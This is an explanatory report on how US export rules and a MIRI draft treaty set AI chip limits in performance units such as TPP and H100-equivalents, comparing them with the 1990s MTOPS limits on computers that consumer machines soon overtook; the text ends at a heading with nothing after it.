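# Chip limits stated in units of performance, and the consumer hardware that grows into them

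## How a chip's speed is measured and turned into a limit

Training the most capable AI systems takes so much arithmetic that only specialised chips can do it fast enough, which makes those chips an attractive target for regulation. The United States restricts exports of fast AI chips to China and some other countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) goes further and contains a draft treaty to halt the development of AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Under their draft, owners would have to move any large group of AI chips into monitored facilities.

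The US rule and the MIRI draft both state their limits in units of computing speed. This avoids relying on product names, which manufacturers can easily change. But computers get faster every few years, while a number in a law stays fixed until someone amends it, so a limit that covers only server hardware when officials write it may later cover a gaming PC. How soon that happens depends largely on what the limit counts.

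The two kinds of hardware that matter most here are data-center chips and gaming cards. A data-center chip is an AI accelerator designed and sold for servers. The usual reference point is the H100, which the US company NVIDIA announced in 2022 and which typically runs in servers of eight. A gaming card is a graphics card for consumers' PCs, such as NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5090. Gaming cards can do AI work too, because drawing a game and running a neural network both require a lot of simple arithmetic in parallel.

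### Operations per second

Most of the computation in a neural network consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Engineers call this step a multiply-accumulate and write it D = A × B + C. By industry convention, it counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single operation, such as a multiplication or an addition, on numbers that can have a fractional part. FLOP/s means FLOPs per second, and one TFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP/s. For whole-number arithmetic, manufacturers use TOPS, trillions of operations per second.

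FLOP measure an amount of work, and FLOP/s measure a speed. People often confuse the two, partly because data sheets use "FLOPS" for the speed. Sixteen H100s, at about 990 TFLOP/s each, do roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so a training run of 10^22 FLOP would take them a little over seven days at full speed. A hardware limit caps the speed and restricts the size of a training run only indirectly, by making a large run take impractically long.

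The speed on a chip's data sheet is a theoretical peak, calculated by multiplying the number of computing units by the operations each unit does per clock tick and the number of ticks per second. *How to calculate the Tensor Core FP16 performance of H100?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, includes the calculation for an older chip, the V100. It has 80 processor blocks, each with 8 "tensor cores" (circuits that do only matrix arithmetic). Each tensor core completes 64 multiply-accumulates per tick, and each of those counts as two operations, so the chip does 80 × 8 × 64 × 2 = 81,920 operations per tick. At 1.367 billion ticks a second, that gives the advertised 112 TFLOP/s.

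The calculation assumes that every unit is working on every clock cycle, which doesn't happen when real programs run. A calculated figure still appeals to regulators because nobody has to run a test or agree on a benchmark to get it.

### Why one chip has many peak speeds

AI chips commonly store numbers in the formats FP16, FP8 and FP4, which use 16, 8 and 4 bits per number. Numbers with fewer bits need less memory and smaller circuits, so a chip can process more of them per second, but with more rounding error. On the H100, going from 16 bits to 8 halves the storage and doubles the speed, according to NVIDIA (2022).

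A chip's stated speed also depends on whether the figure assumes sparsity. A developer can set some of a network's numbers to zero in a regular pattern that the chip recognises, which lets the chip skip the multiplications by zero. A sparse figure counts the skipped multiplications as though the chip had done them, which usually doubles the stated speed. A dense figure measures the chip's speed when it skips nothing.

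NVIDIA's launch table for the H100 gave preliminary, rounded speeds of 1,000 TFLOP/s dense and 2,000 sparse at 16 bits, and 2,000 dense and 4,000 sparse at 8 bits. The company's current product page gives one number per format, 1,979 at 16 bits and 3,958 at 8 bits, each with an asterisk. Comparison with the launch table shows that these are sparse figures. They are for the SXM version of the chip, whose lowest speed on the same page is 34 TFLOP/s, for the ordinary 64-bit arithmetic that physicists use. The "peak speed" of one chip can therefore be correctly given as 34 TFLOP/s or as 3,958, more than a hundred times higher, depending on the type of arithmetic.

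Advertised speeds for consumer hardware can also be misleading. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists 3,352 "AI TOPS" without giving the number format or mentioning sparsity. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* explains that this figure is for 4-bit arithmetic; at 8 bits the card reaches 1,676, against 1,321 for its predecessor, the RTX 4090. These figures almost certainly assume sparsity, because the RTX 4090's dense 8-bit speed is about 660 TFLOP/s. The RTX 5090's would then be about 838 TFLOP/s, a quarter of the advertised figure.

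### Total processing performance

A rule that said only "no chips above 500 trillion operations per second" would invite an argument about which operations. The US government's answer is a score, total processing performance (TPP), whose definition stands in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 converts these to operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the figure on the data sheet. Bit length is the size in bits of the longest input to the multiplication. Exporters must use dense figures, add up all the processing units on the chip, and take the highest speed the manufacturer claims. If different formats give different scores, the highest counts.

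Multiplying by bit length is what makes the score fairly indifferent to format. If halving the bits doubles the speed, the product stays put. The Federal Register text has an example at 4,800, one of the US control levels: a chip gets there with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or with 300 trillion at 16 bits. Here is the calculation for the H100, from the speeds on NVIDIA's product page, with the sparse figures halved and rounded:

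| Format on the H100 | Bit length | Dense peak, trillions of operations per second | Speed × bit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 (tensor cores) | 64 | 67 | 4,288 |
| FP32 | 32 | 67 | 2,144 |
| FP16 (tensor cores) | 16 | 990 | 15,840 |
| FP8 (tensor cores) | 8 | 1,980 | 15,840 |

The H100's TPP is therefore 15,840. The first two rows show why the definition has to specify the highest score. Otherwise, an exporter could use the 32-bit speed and declare less than a seventh of the chip's true score.

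Confusing sparse and dense speeds throws the result off by a factor of two. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*, an explainer on the 2023 rule, treats 989 TFLOP/s as the H100's sparse 16-bit speed, halves it and multiplies by 16 to get a TPP of 7,912. But 989 is already the dense figure, so the correct TPP is twice as high. The confusion is understandable, because NVIDIA's product page also lists 989 as a *sparse* speed for a different format, TF32. The error made no difference here, since 7,912 is still far above 4,800. But it would put any chip with a true score between 4,800 and 9,600 below that level, and the best gaming cards are now in that range. The opposite mistake doubles the score. Multiplying the RTX 5090's sparse figure of 3,352 by 4 bits gives 13,408, or 85% of an H100's TPP, while the dense figure gives 6,704, or 42%.

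US rules also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The area includes only silicon made by modern manufacturing processes with non-planar transistors. The H100 has an area of 814 mm², which gives it a density of about 19.5. The export regulations still use TPP as well. In a copy that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026, applicants for a licence to ship AI hardware must state the aggregate TPP of each export item, which is the sum over all its chips.

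### The H100-equivalent

TPP is precise but means little to most people. "As much computing as 100,000 H100s" is easier to picture, so analysts and treaty drafters now count in H100-equivalents, though they don't all define the unit the same way.

Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 990 TFLOP/s in FP16 "or" a TPP of 15,840. For the H100 itself the two halves of the definition agree. For other chips they need not, and though the authors add up TPP when they compute the size of a group of chips, their formula lacks the US clause about taking the highest score over formats. (A warning to anyone checking the arithmetic: 15,840 turns up twice in their draft, once as the TPP of a single H100 and once as the combined 16-bit speed, in TFLOP/s, of the sixteen H100s at which their monitoring would begin. Sixteen bits and sixteen chips happen to give the same product.)

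In *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of how many AI chips companies have sold, the research organisation Epoch AI rates each chip by dividing its peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 scores about 2.3. Epoch AI chose 8-bit speed because it believes major laboratories now widely use 8-bit formats to train and run models. It acknowledges that 16-bit speed or TPP can give different ratios, but thinks the choice rarely matters because halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed.

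Usually, yes. The exception is NVIDIA's GB300, from the generation called Blackwell. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, has the figures for it and for its sibling, the GB200:

| Chip | Dense 4-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | Dense 8-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | TPP | H100-equivalents by TPP | H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
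| H100 | none | 1,979 | 15,840 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GB200 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| GB300 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 60,000 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

On the GB200, 4-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast as 8-bit, so the choice of definition makes no difference. On the GB300, 4-bit runs three times as fast as 8-bit. NVIDIA confirms the 4-bit figure in its description of the chip, at 15 petaFLOPS (15,000 TFLOP/s) dense. Under the highest-score clause, TPP therefore rises by half, although 8-bit speed is unchanged. If 16-bit speed is half of 8-bit speed, as on the H100, a definition by 16-bit speed also gives about 2.5.

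Five of these chips add up to about 19 H100-equivalents by TPP, but fewer than 13 by 8-bit speed. Somebody who owns five would therefore be over a limit of 16 H100-equivalents by the first measure and under it by the second.

Which number is fairer depends on whether anyone can use the 4-bit speed. In December 2025 IFP reported, from conversations with industry experts, that AI companies were not yet using it to train models. Most published models had used 16-bit formats, 8-bit training was still spreading, and the best evidence for 4-bit training was NVIDIA's own research on a small model with 12 billion parameters. IFP therefore considers TPP misleading for comparing chip generations and prefers 8-bit speed. That judgement reflects practice at the time, and IFP expected 4-bit use to grow. A treaty drafter might reasonably prefer to count a capability before people have learned to use it,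 but a chip can then move closer to the limit through a feature that does little for training.

### Limits on chips and limits on performance

A cap on the number of chips allows more computing power as each chip improves, although it is simpler to check than a performance limit, since no one needs to know about bit lengths to confirm that a building holds fewer than a thousand chips. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs grew by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. The average chip therefore went from about 2.1 H100-equivalents to 2.5 in three months. If a cap had held the number of chips constant, computing power would still have risen by about a fifth.

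Counting chips also requires deciding what counts as one chip. Blackwell Ultra, the design inside the GB300, consists of two pieces of silicon that work as a single processor, and a cap on the number of chips would give manufacturers a strong incentive to join more pieces into each one.

A limit on performance closes that route, but as chips get faster, it takes fewer of them to reach the limit. Suppose, for illustration, that the best chip on sale matches the H100 today and gets 1.6 times faster each year. Under a cap of 1,000 chips, an owner who replaces them all after five years has about ten times the computing power and still complies. Under a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, an owner reaches the limit with sixteen chips today, about four after three years, and one after six. The permitted computing power stays the same, but the hardware needed to provide it shrinks from a rack of expensive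 servers to one board in one machine. Consumer hardware is less powerful and will get there later, but it has less far to go to reach a limit that applies to each chip separately, as the US export levels do.

### What the scores leave out

Neither TPP nor the H100-equivalent includes memory, which holds a model's numbers while the chip works on them. Memory capacity is how much data the chip can hold, and bandwidth is how fast the data move from memory to the computing units. Large models are also spread over many chips, which exchange intermediate results over links and sit idle when those links are too slow.

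High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the fast memory used in data-center chips. It is stacked in the same package as the processor, which saves power and space compared with the GDDR memory in ordinary graphics cards, according to NVIDIA's white paper on the H100. The H100 has 80 GB of HBM, while the RTX 5090 has 32 GB of GDDR. Some workstations and laptops use unified memory, a single pool that the main processor shares with the graphics or AI unit. It can hold models too large for any gaming card, but it is normally much slower than HBM.

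Scher and colleagues judge that operations per second matter more than high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or anything else on the data sheet. IFP supports this for training on data-center chips, where it finds that processing speed is typically the bottleneck. But when a chip runs a finished model, it has to read through the model's numbers again for each new piece of text, and its computing units spend much of their time waiting for memory.

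TPP can be a poor measure of a chip's usefulness, as NVIDIA's H20 shows. NVIDIA reduced the chip's arithmetic speed for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule, and its TPP is 2,368, about 15% of the H100's. But according to specifications published by Tom's Hardware, it has 96 GB of HBM, more than the H100, with a bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35, and the same 900-gigabyte-per-second links to neighbouring chips. IFP rates it as highly competitive for its price in some kinds of inference. The H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, has the same TPP as the H100 but 40% more bandwidth, and NVIDIA claims it runs large language models up to twice as fast.

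## Computer export limits of the 1990s and the personal computers that overtook them

The US rule for AI chips had a predecessor in 1991, when the United States began to restrict exports of fast computers by a single performance score. Before the decade ended, an Apple desktop computer had exceeded one of the limits.

Until the mid-1980s, American companies needed government approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. The personal computer made that impractical. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study sponsored by the Commerce and Defense Departments, describes how factories around the world made millions of small machines and sold them through too many dealers to track. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on the first of these machines, and companies could freely export the IBM PC-XT. Controls remained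 on the largest machines. Under a 1984 agreement between the United States and Japan, the main rival producer, the two governments at first worked from a list naming the ten or so fastest models.

### MTOPS and the country tiers

In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a score called composite theoretical performance (CTP). CoCom, the committee through which Western states coordinated their export controls, had approved it the year before. The formula starts with the speed of each type of computing element in a machine, adjusts for the length of the numbers it handles, and makes a smaller allowance for how fast data move inside the machine. The score is expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. One MTOPS is roughly a million FLOP/s, though the score also covers arithmetic on whole numbers. Like TPP, CTP is calculated from the hardware specification alone,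 but it rates a whole computer with all its processors.

The 1991 limit was 195 MTOPS. An H100 does 64-bit arithmetic about 340,000 times as fast as that. Any computer at or above the limit counted as a supercomputer, and its buyer might have to accept safeguards such as round-the-clock surveillance or audits of how the machine was used. By early 1993 the workstation maker Silicon Graphics was building machines above the limit, and an employee challenged President Clinton about it when he visited. His administration wanted to raise the limit to 2,000 MTOPS but settled with Japan on 1,500. In February 1994 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security) put the new limit into US law through *Computers* (1994).

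In January 1996 the administration sorted all countries into four tiers. Tier 1 held close allies, tier 2 held countries of little concern, and tier 3 held countries that might pose a security or proliferation risk, such as China, India and Russia. The new rules essentially prohibited exports of high-performance computers to tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, according to the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress (GAO 1998). In tier 3, sales to military buyers required a licence above 2,000 MTOPS and sales to civilian buyers only above 7,000, and the exporter decided which kind of buyer it had.

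Congress disliked that arrangement. The defence authorisation act for 1998, which Clinton signed in November 1997, required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Government agencies then had ten days to object. The President could raise the notification level, but the new level took effect only 180 days after he sent Congress a report.

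### From 1,500 to 190,000 MTOPS in eight years

| Date in force | MTOPS | What the number governed |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 2,000 and 7,000 | Licences for military and civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| February 1998 | 2,000 | Notification before exports to tier 3 |
| January 2000 | 6,500 | Notification before exports to tier 3 |
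| August 2000 | 28,000 | Licences for tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Licences for tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Licences for tier 3 |

The civilian limit for tier 3 rose 27-fold between 1996 and 2002, an average of one doubling about every fifteen months. The 1996 levels stood for three and a half years, until Clinton announced a revision in July 1999. He announced two more in February and August 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) put the August levels into the regulations, citing continuing technological advance in the computer industry. It also set a limit of 45,000 MTOPS for tier 2. That limit lasted about three months, until the government merged tier 2 into tier 1 in January 2001 and let both buy computers of any speed without an individual licence.

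President Bush raised the limit in January 2002 in response to Intel's new Itanium processors. According to IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions*, his administration told Congress that machines with up to 32 of these processors would become widely available early that year, and that foreign buyers would get them elsewhere if American companies couldn't sell them. The administration also gave evidence that countries could link many small computers into a system that rivalled a supercomputer.

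The waiting period made the notification level lag behind the licence level. The August 2000 licence level applied at once, as GAO noted, but the matching change in the notification level had to wait 180 days. The Commerce Department's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) says the change took effect on 28 February 2001. By then the government had already published the next increase.

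### The Power Mac G4

Apple unveiled the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for the general market, in August 1999. Telecom Live's *As Anthropic's AI models face 'export ban'* reports second-hand that Steve Jobs told an audience at Apple Expo the machine was so fast that the US government classified it as a supercomputer. A television advertisement showed tanks surrounding the computer while the narrator announced that, for the first time in history, a personal computer had been "classified as a weapon", as quoted in Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40*.

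A gigaflop, a billion FLOP/s, is roughly 1,000 MTOPS, half the lowest limit then in force, so reaching one gigaflop can't have triggered the controls on the Power Mac G4, as the usual account claims. That account also says Apple could not ship to more than 50 countries. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* gives a range of 0.8 to 3.2 gigaflops for the slowest model, at 400 MHz. Only the top of that range, a theoretical peak, puts the machine over 2,000 MTOPS. The official score will have differed somewhat from 3,200, since MTOPS and megaflops are only roughly the same, but it would have been well under 7,000.

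A computer in that band needed a notification before it went to a civilian buyer in a tier 3 country, and at most a licence if the buyer was military. Either requirement was a nuisance for a company that sold thousands of desktop machines through dealers, but neither was a ban. The 50 countries in the story include Iraq and North Korea, where US embargoes blocked far more than fast computers, and China, where Apple mostly had paperwork to do. No one classified the machine as a weapon. The Commerce Department ran these controls, which covered goods with both civilian and military uses, while the State Department had a separate list for arms. Jobs's term "supercomputer" was more accurate, because a machine that fast would have met the government's 1994 definition.

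The restriction was also short. Tom's Hardware reports that the threshold rose to 6.5 gigaflops in January 2000, after which Apple could export the G4 freely again. That was six months after the July 1999 revision, which matches the length of the waiting period. The President had therefore announced the higher levels before Apple showed the computer, and the G4 seems to have been restricted under an old threshold that was already due to be replaced.

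### The PlayStation 2

Sony launched the PlayStation 2 in Japan on 4 March 2000 and shipped 1.4 million in the first month. In April the Japanese press reported that the trade ministry had put the console under export control. DVD Review's *Does the Cold War loom again as Japan restricts export*, citing the Kyodo news agency, reports that the ministry had designated the console and its eight-megabyte memory card as "general-purpose products related to conventional weapons" because they contained components that could be used in a missile guidance system. It was the first games console to fall under Japan's foreign trade law. The Los Angeles Times' *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License* reports that exporting without a permit could bring up to five years in prison or a fine of $18,900.

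None of the reports mentions a performance limit, although people often tell this story alongside Apple's as another case of a consumer product too fast for export law. Quang Hong, an editor at the games trade site Gamasutra, wrote that the ministry first acted in March because of the console's encryption technology and added the concern about weapons in April. Japanese law set the limit by price, requiring a licence for any export of possible military technology worth more than $472, so a traveller could take one console abroad without a licence but not two.

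According to Widescreen Review, Sony expected to get its permit, pointed out that the law had covered some of its earlier products too, and told reporters that the restriction was little more than extra paperwork. The ministry soon simplified the procedure. DVD Review's *Do they know what they want?* quotes the trade minister, Takashi Fukaya, as explaining, "It is, after all, a general-purpose product," which had been equally true in March. Neither government held back a mass-market machine for long, and Apple used the restriction in an advertising campaign.

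### The lower bound of controllability

Goodman and colleagues set out in 1995 to give the American limit a justification that officials could check and repeat. In their view, controls on fast computers make sense only if important military problems require such computers, hostile countries can use the results, and the computers have features that make control possible.

The first and third conditions give a lower and an upper bound for the limit. The lower one, called the lower bound of controllability, is the speed of the fastest computer that is too common and easy to obtain to control, or of the fastest that the countries of concern can already get at home, whichever is higher. The upper bound is the minimum performance needed for the least demanding feared application that is still above the lower bound. A limit below the lower bound burdens sellers without stopping buyers, and a limit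 above the upper bound lets through machines it is meant to stop. If the lower bound exceeds the performance needed for every feared application, no useful limit exists. The same reasoning can apply to AI chips.

The lower bound depended on how hard it was to keep track of particular products. The factors were a machine's size, age and entry price, the number in use, whether independent dealers sold it, and how easily a customer could add processors. Vendors said they could no longer track every machine once somewhere between 200 and several thousand were installed. Multiprocessor servers such as the Silicon Graphics Challenge, with several thousand units installed, set the bound in 1995. A related model cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with eighteen. Anyone could legally buy a small one and later add enough processor boards to exceed the limit without the manufacturer knowing.

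The paper assumed that such a machine becomes uncontrollable about two years after it first ships, once a second-hand market exists. Forecasting was therefore possible, because the machines that would be uncontrollable in 1997 were already coming onto the market. The estimates were about 4,200 MTOPS for 1995, 4,800 for 1996 and 7,600 for 1997, and more than 16,000 before the end of the decade. Home-grown computers in Russia, China and India no longer affected the result, since Western workstations and servers had overtaken them. Clusters of networked workstations didn't affect it either. The paper accepted that nobody could control clusters, but judged them too slow at exchanging data for many problems, and there was no approved way to score them in CTP.

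To find the upper bound, the study reviewed about 700 Defense Department computing projects and interviewed the people behind a small fraction of them. It asked each for the weakest computer that would still do the job, then looked up that computer's CTP. This was an unusual question for engineers, who normally ask for more computing power, and the study acknowledged that the answers could be subjective. Many projects needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, which was already beyond control. The computing needed to design a working nuclear weapon was also beyond control. But one group of applications, including radar image processing and acoustic sensor development, began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and another, including weather forecasting for military operations, began at about 10,000.

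In 1995, therefore, a limit could reasonably be set anywhere from about 4,200 to 7,000 MTOPS. The study forecast that the lower bound would pass the first group of applications in 1997 and most of the second before 2000. After that, the policy would depend on new and more demanding uses, which the study expected to appear. It recommended a review at least every twelve months.

The 7,000 MTOPS limit for civilian buyers was at the top of the estimated range, but the 2,000 limit for military buyers was less than half the level estimated to be enforceable. Congress added a notification band from 2,000 to 7,000, which was entirely below the estimate for 1997. By the standards of 1995, four years before it went on sale, a Power Mac at 3,200 would have been impossible to control.

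Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise with Patrick Homer in 1998. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, they found that controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past". High-performance computing had plenty of military applications, but it had become hard to name any that were extremely important, likely to interest a hostile country, and impossible without a computer whose export the United States could control.

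### The auditors' objections

The 1995 study was a key element in the decision to relax the rules in 1996. According to the summary of its 1998 report *Export Controls*, GAO found no empirical evidence or analysis to support the study's conclusion that these computers were uncontrollable, whether because they were available worldwide or because the government lacked the resources to control them. GAO also criticized the lack of analysis of how particular countries would use faster computers, except in the case of nuclear weapons.

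The first charge is partly fair. Goodman and colleagues describe in detail how vendors lose track of their products, but they say little about the resources needed to stop this beyond their belief that government and industry don't have them. They had about three months for the project and expected some errors. On the second charge, they included a rough table of what selected countries could do and left the rest of the question to foreign-policy officials and the intelligence services, which was reasonable provided that those officials and services did the work.

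GAO also complained that exporters had to tell civilian from military buyers, which is difficult in China, and that the sales records they had to file were incomplete. According to a House of Representatives report, *Concerns Over High Performance*, a shipment without a licence to any country except Japan was in itself a sign of a violation before 1996. Afterwards, the Commerce Department had to show that the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer was engaged in military or proliferation work.

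A subcommittee of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs held a hearing on GAO's findings in 1998. The administration argued that events had proved the 1995 study right. When the Bureau of Export Administration released the 1998 study, it said the earlier one had correctly predicted that computers of over 2,000 MTOPS would be in wide commercial use by 1997. But the 1995 study had forecast about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997, so the bureau was confirming a much weaker claim than the study had made. The bureau made a stronger argument when it cited the worldwide trade in new and used machines, some of it by mail order.

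By 2000 GAO had concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective, because a country could link smaller computers into a cluster of up to 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. It still objected to the way the limit was raised. The 1998 act required the President to tell Congress three things about each increase: whether other countries already sold such computers, what all their potential military uses were, and how those uses would affect national security. When GAO examined the increase to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002, it found that the President's report had concentrated on the first and had not fully dealt with the other two. GAO's positions are compatible, because a government that can't enforce a limit may still need to know what its adversaries will do with the computers.

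### Adjusted peak performance

The 190,000 MTOPS limit lasted longer than the others, partly because the rules adopted it in stages. Since early 2002, the United States had allowed sales to tier 3 countries up to that level under a license exception, but the basic control level, at which a computer became subject to the high-performance rules, stayed at 28,000. The basic level followed the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of governments that succeeded CoCom. Its members agreed to raise it to 190,000 in December 2002, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) made the same change to US regulations a year later.

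In December 2005 the Wassenaar members agreed to replace CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), and the United States adopted it in April 2006 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). APP counts only floating-point operations on numbers of at least 64 bits and leaves out whole-number arithmetic. It is the sum of the processors' peak speeds, each multiplied by a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, or 0.3 for all others. It is measured in weighted teraflops, or trillions of weighted operations per second.

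Computers kept getting faster under the new formula, and governments have raised the APP limit at least twice since, in 2011 and 2016. Both times, the Wassenaar members had to agree before the President reported to Congress. For the 2011 increase, the members agreed in December 2009 and the President reported fourteen months later, according to the dates in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

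## The US export rule for AI chips and the RTX 4090

The limit on adjusted peak performance rose again, from 29 weighted teraflops to 70 by late 2023, but that measure doesn't count the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that AI chips mostly do. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore added a separate control that scores each chip. A year later it revised the control, and the new version covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers.

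### The October 2022 rule

BIS added entry 3A090 to the US list of controlled goods. Under the October 2022 text in the Federal Register, a chip needed a licence for export to China if it met both of two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operations, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to be able to exchange data with chips other than working memory at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions. BIS would review most applications with a presumption of denial.

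The bandwidth condition made sense because a large model spread over many chips runs more slowly when the links between them are slow. Both thresholds were also close to the specifications of NVIDIA's A100, a data-center chip from 2020 with a score of 4,992 and a link bandwidth of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so NVIDIA needed to change only one specification. For the Chinese market, it made the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. It followed with the H800, an H100 with its links slowed from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. The H800 kept the H100's speed in AI arithmetic, so its score was still more than three times the limit.

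The RTX 4090 went on sale on 12 October 2022, five days after BIS released the rule. Its score was over 4,800, but the card has no dedicated links to other graphics cards. It communicates through the PC's expansion slot at about 64 gigabytes per second in both directions combined, roughly a tenth of the bandwidth limit, so anyone could still ship it to China without a licence.

### The October 2023 rule

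In October 2023 BIS wrote that it had learned of chips outside the existing rule with "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new rule dropped the bandwidth condition, as the National Law Review reported. In a reply to a commenter, printed with the rule in the Federal Register, BIS wrote that the revised entry, 3A090, kept the condition, but the text of that entry does not contain it. A bandwidth figure of 150 gigabytes per second remains only in 3A991, a separate entry with much milder restrictions.

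BIS also revised the score and named it total processing performance. The 2022 text based the bit length on the longest input or output of an operation. Under a literal reading, a multiplication of two 8-bit numbers with a 16-bit result counted as 16-bit arithmetic, which doubled the score. The 2023 definition uses only the bit length of the inputs to the multiplication.

An exporter now has to establish the chip's TPP, its performance density, and whether the manufacturer designed or marketed it for data centers. For shipments to China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo, the 2023 rule works out like this:

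| TPP | Performance density | Data-center chip | Any other chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence | notification |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | licence | not covered |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | notification | not covered |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | notification | not covered |
| all other combinations | | not covered | not covered |

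"Not covered" means only that 3A090 does not cover the chip, and another entry may still apply. The rule also extended the licence requirement to dozens more countries, because BIS worried about chips reaching China through them. BIS would presume approval of licence applications for most buyers in those countries.

### How performance density works

If the rule limited only TPP, a manufacturer could divide a fast chip into several slower ones and sell them together. For example, if the H100's design were cut into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,960, below 4,800, and a buyer could put four of them in one server. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so the density would stay at about 19.5, more than three times the 5.92 at which a data-center chip needs a licence. Dividing the chip helps only if each piece has a TPP below 1,600, which would require cutting the H100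 into ten pieces.

To reduce density, the manufacturer has to spread the same speed over more silicon. It can't add cheap silicon from an old process, because the definition of area excludes it. A data-center chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs about 750 mm² to avoid the rule altogether, which is close to the largest chip that factories normally make. NVIDIA's H20 has a TPP of 2,368. On a chip the size of the H100's, that gives a density of about 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. The H20 therefore uses a very large and expensive piece of silicon for modest arithmetic speed.

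### Chips for data centers and chips for everyone else

Density limits would have covered many gaming cards, since every recent graphics chip has a lot of computing power for its area. The GeForce RTX 4070, a mid-range card that NVIDIA launched at $599 in 2023, has a TPP of about 1,865 and a density of about 6.3, so it would have needed a licence if it had been a data-center chip.

BIS prevented this with a note to 3A090 that excludes any chip with a TPP below 4,800 if the manufacturer neither designed nor marketed it for data centers. BIS said it wanted to keep the rule from covering more non-data-center chips over time. The exclusion does that for mid-range cards for now, but its ceiling is also fixed. In the same document, BIS acknowledged that it might have to re-evaluate such parameters and promised regular reviews.

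Consumer hardware had already passed a much lower limit in the same rules. Entry 3A991 covers chips that do 8 trillion operations per second or more, whatever the bit length, and requires a license for a few destinations such as Iran and North Korea. In 2022 Apple was selling a phone whose AI unit alone did about 17 trillion. BIS kept the limit at 8 trillion in the 2023 rule and made these chips eligible for an existing license exception for consumer communication devices.

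The rule doesn't define "designed or marketed for use in datacenters", and BIS asked the public to help make the phrase more specific. The test depends on the manufacturer's intention, so an RTX 4090 installed in a server rack is still a gaming card. NVIDIA's L40S, a data-center card with a TPP of about 5,860, uses the same silicon design as the RTX 4090. Exporting the L40S to China requires a licence, while exporting the RTX 4090 there requires only a notification.

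The rule also covers computers that contain a controlled chip, including a finished gaming PC with an RTX 4090. One commenter asked BIS to exempt civilian machines with only one controlled chip, but BIS refused because exporters could then have evaded the rule by shipping chips inside computers.

### The notification route

BIS called its new license exception, Notified Advanced Computing, a measure for "Consumer-Grade ICs With AI Capabilities", although slower data-center chips also qualify. The exporter must have a written purchase order and notify BIS before the first shipment to China. BIS and other agencies have 25 days to review the notification. If none of them objects, the exporter receives a confirmation number on the 25th day and can ship. Otherwise, the exporter must apply for a license.

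BIS added some details to the rule in corrections published in the Federal Register in April 2024. The exporter has to supply the chip's TPP and density, and a data sheet or other document showing what the manufacturer designed the chip for and how it markets it. If BIS requires a licence for a gaming card, it decides case by case because it considers such chips less sensitive. Exporters don't have to notify anyone when they send these chips to countries outside the arms-embargo group.

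On paper, the notification requirement is far from a ban, but it suits sales to a known company better than sales through shops. A single notification can cover several shipments only if they contain the same product and go to the same end user. NVIDIA's gaming cards reach their owners through board makers, distributors and retailers, so it is hard to see how a seller could name each card's end user in advance. Goodman and colleagues would have recognised this difficulty from the computer trade of the 1990s.

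### Why the RTX 4090 is over the limit

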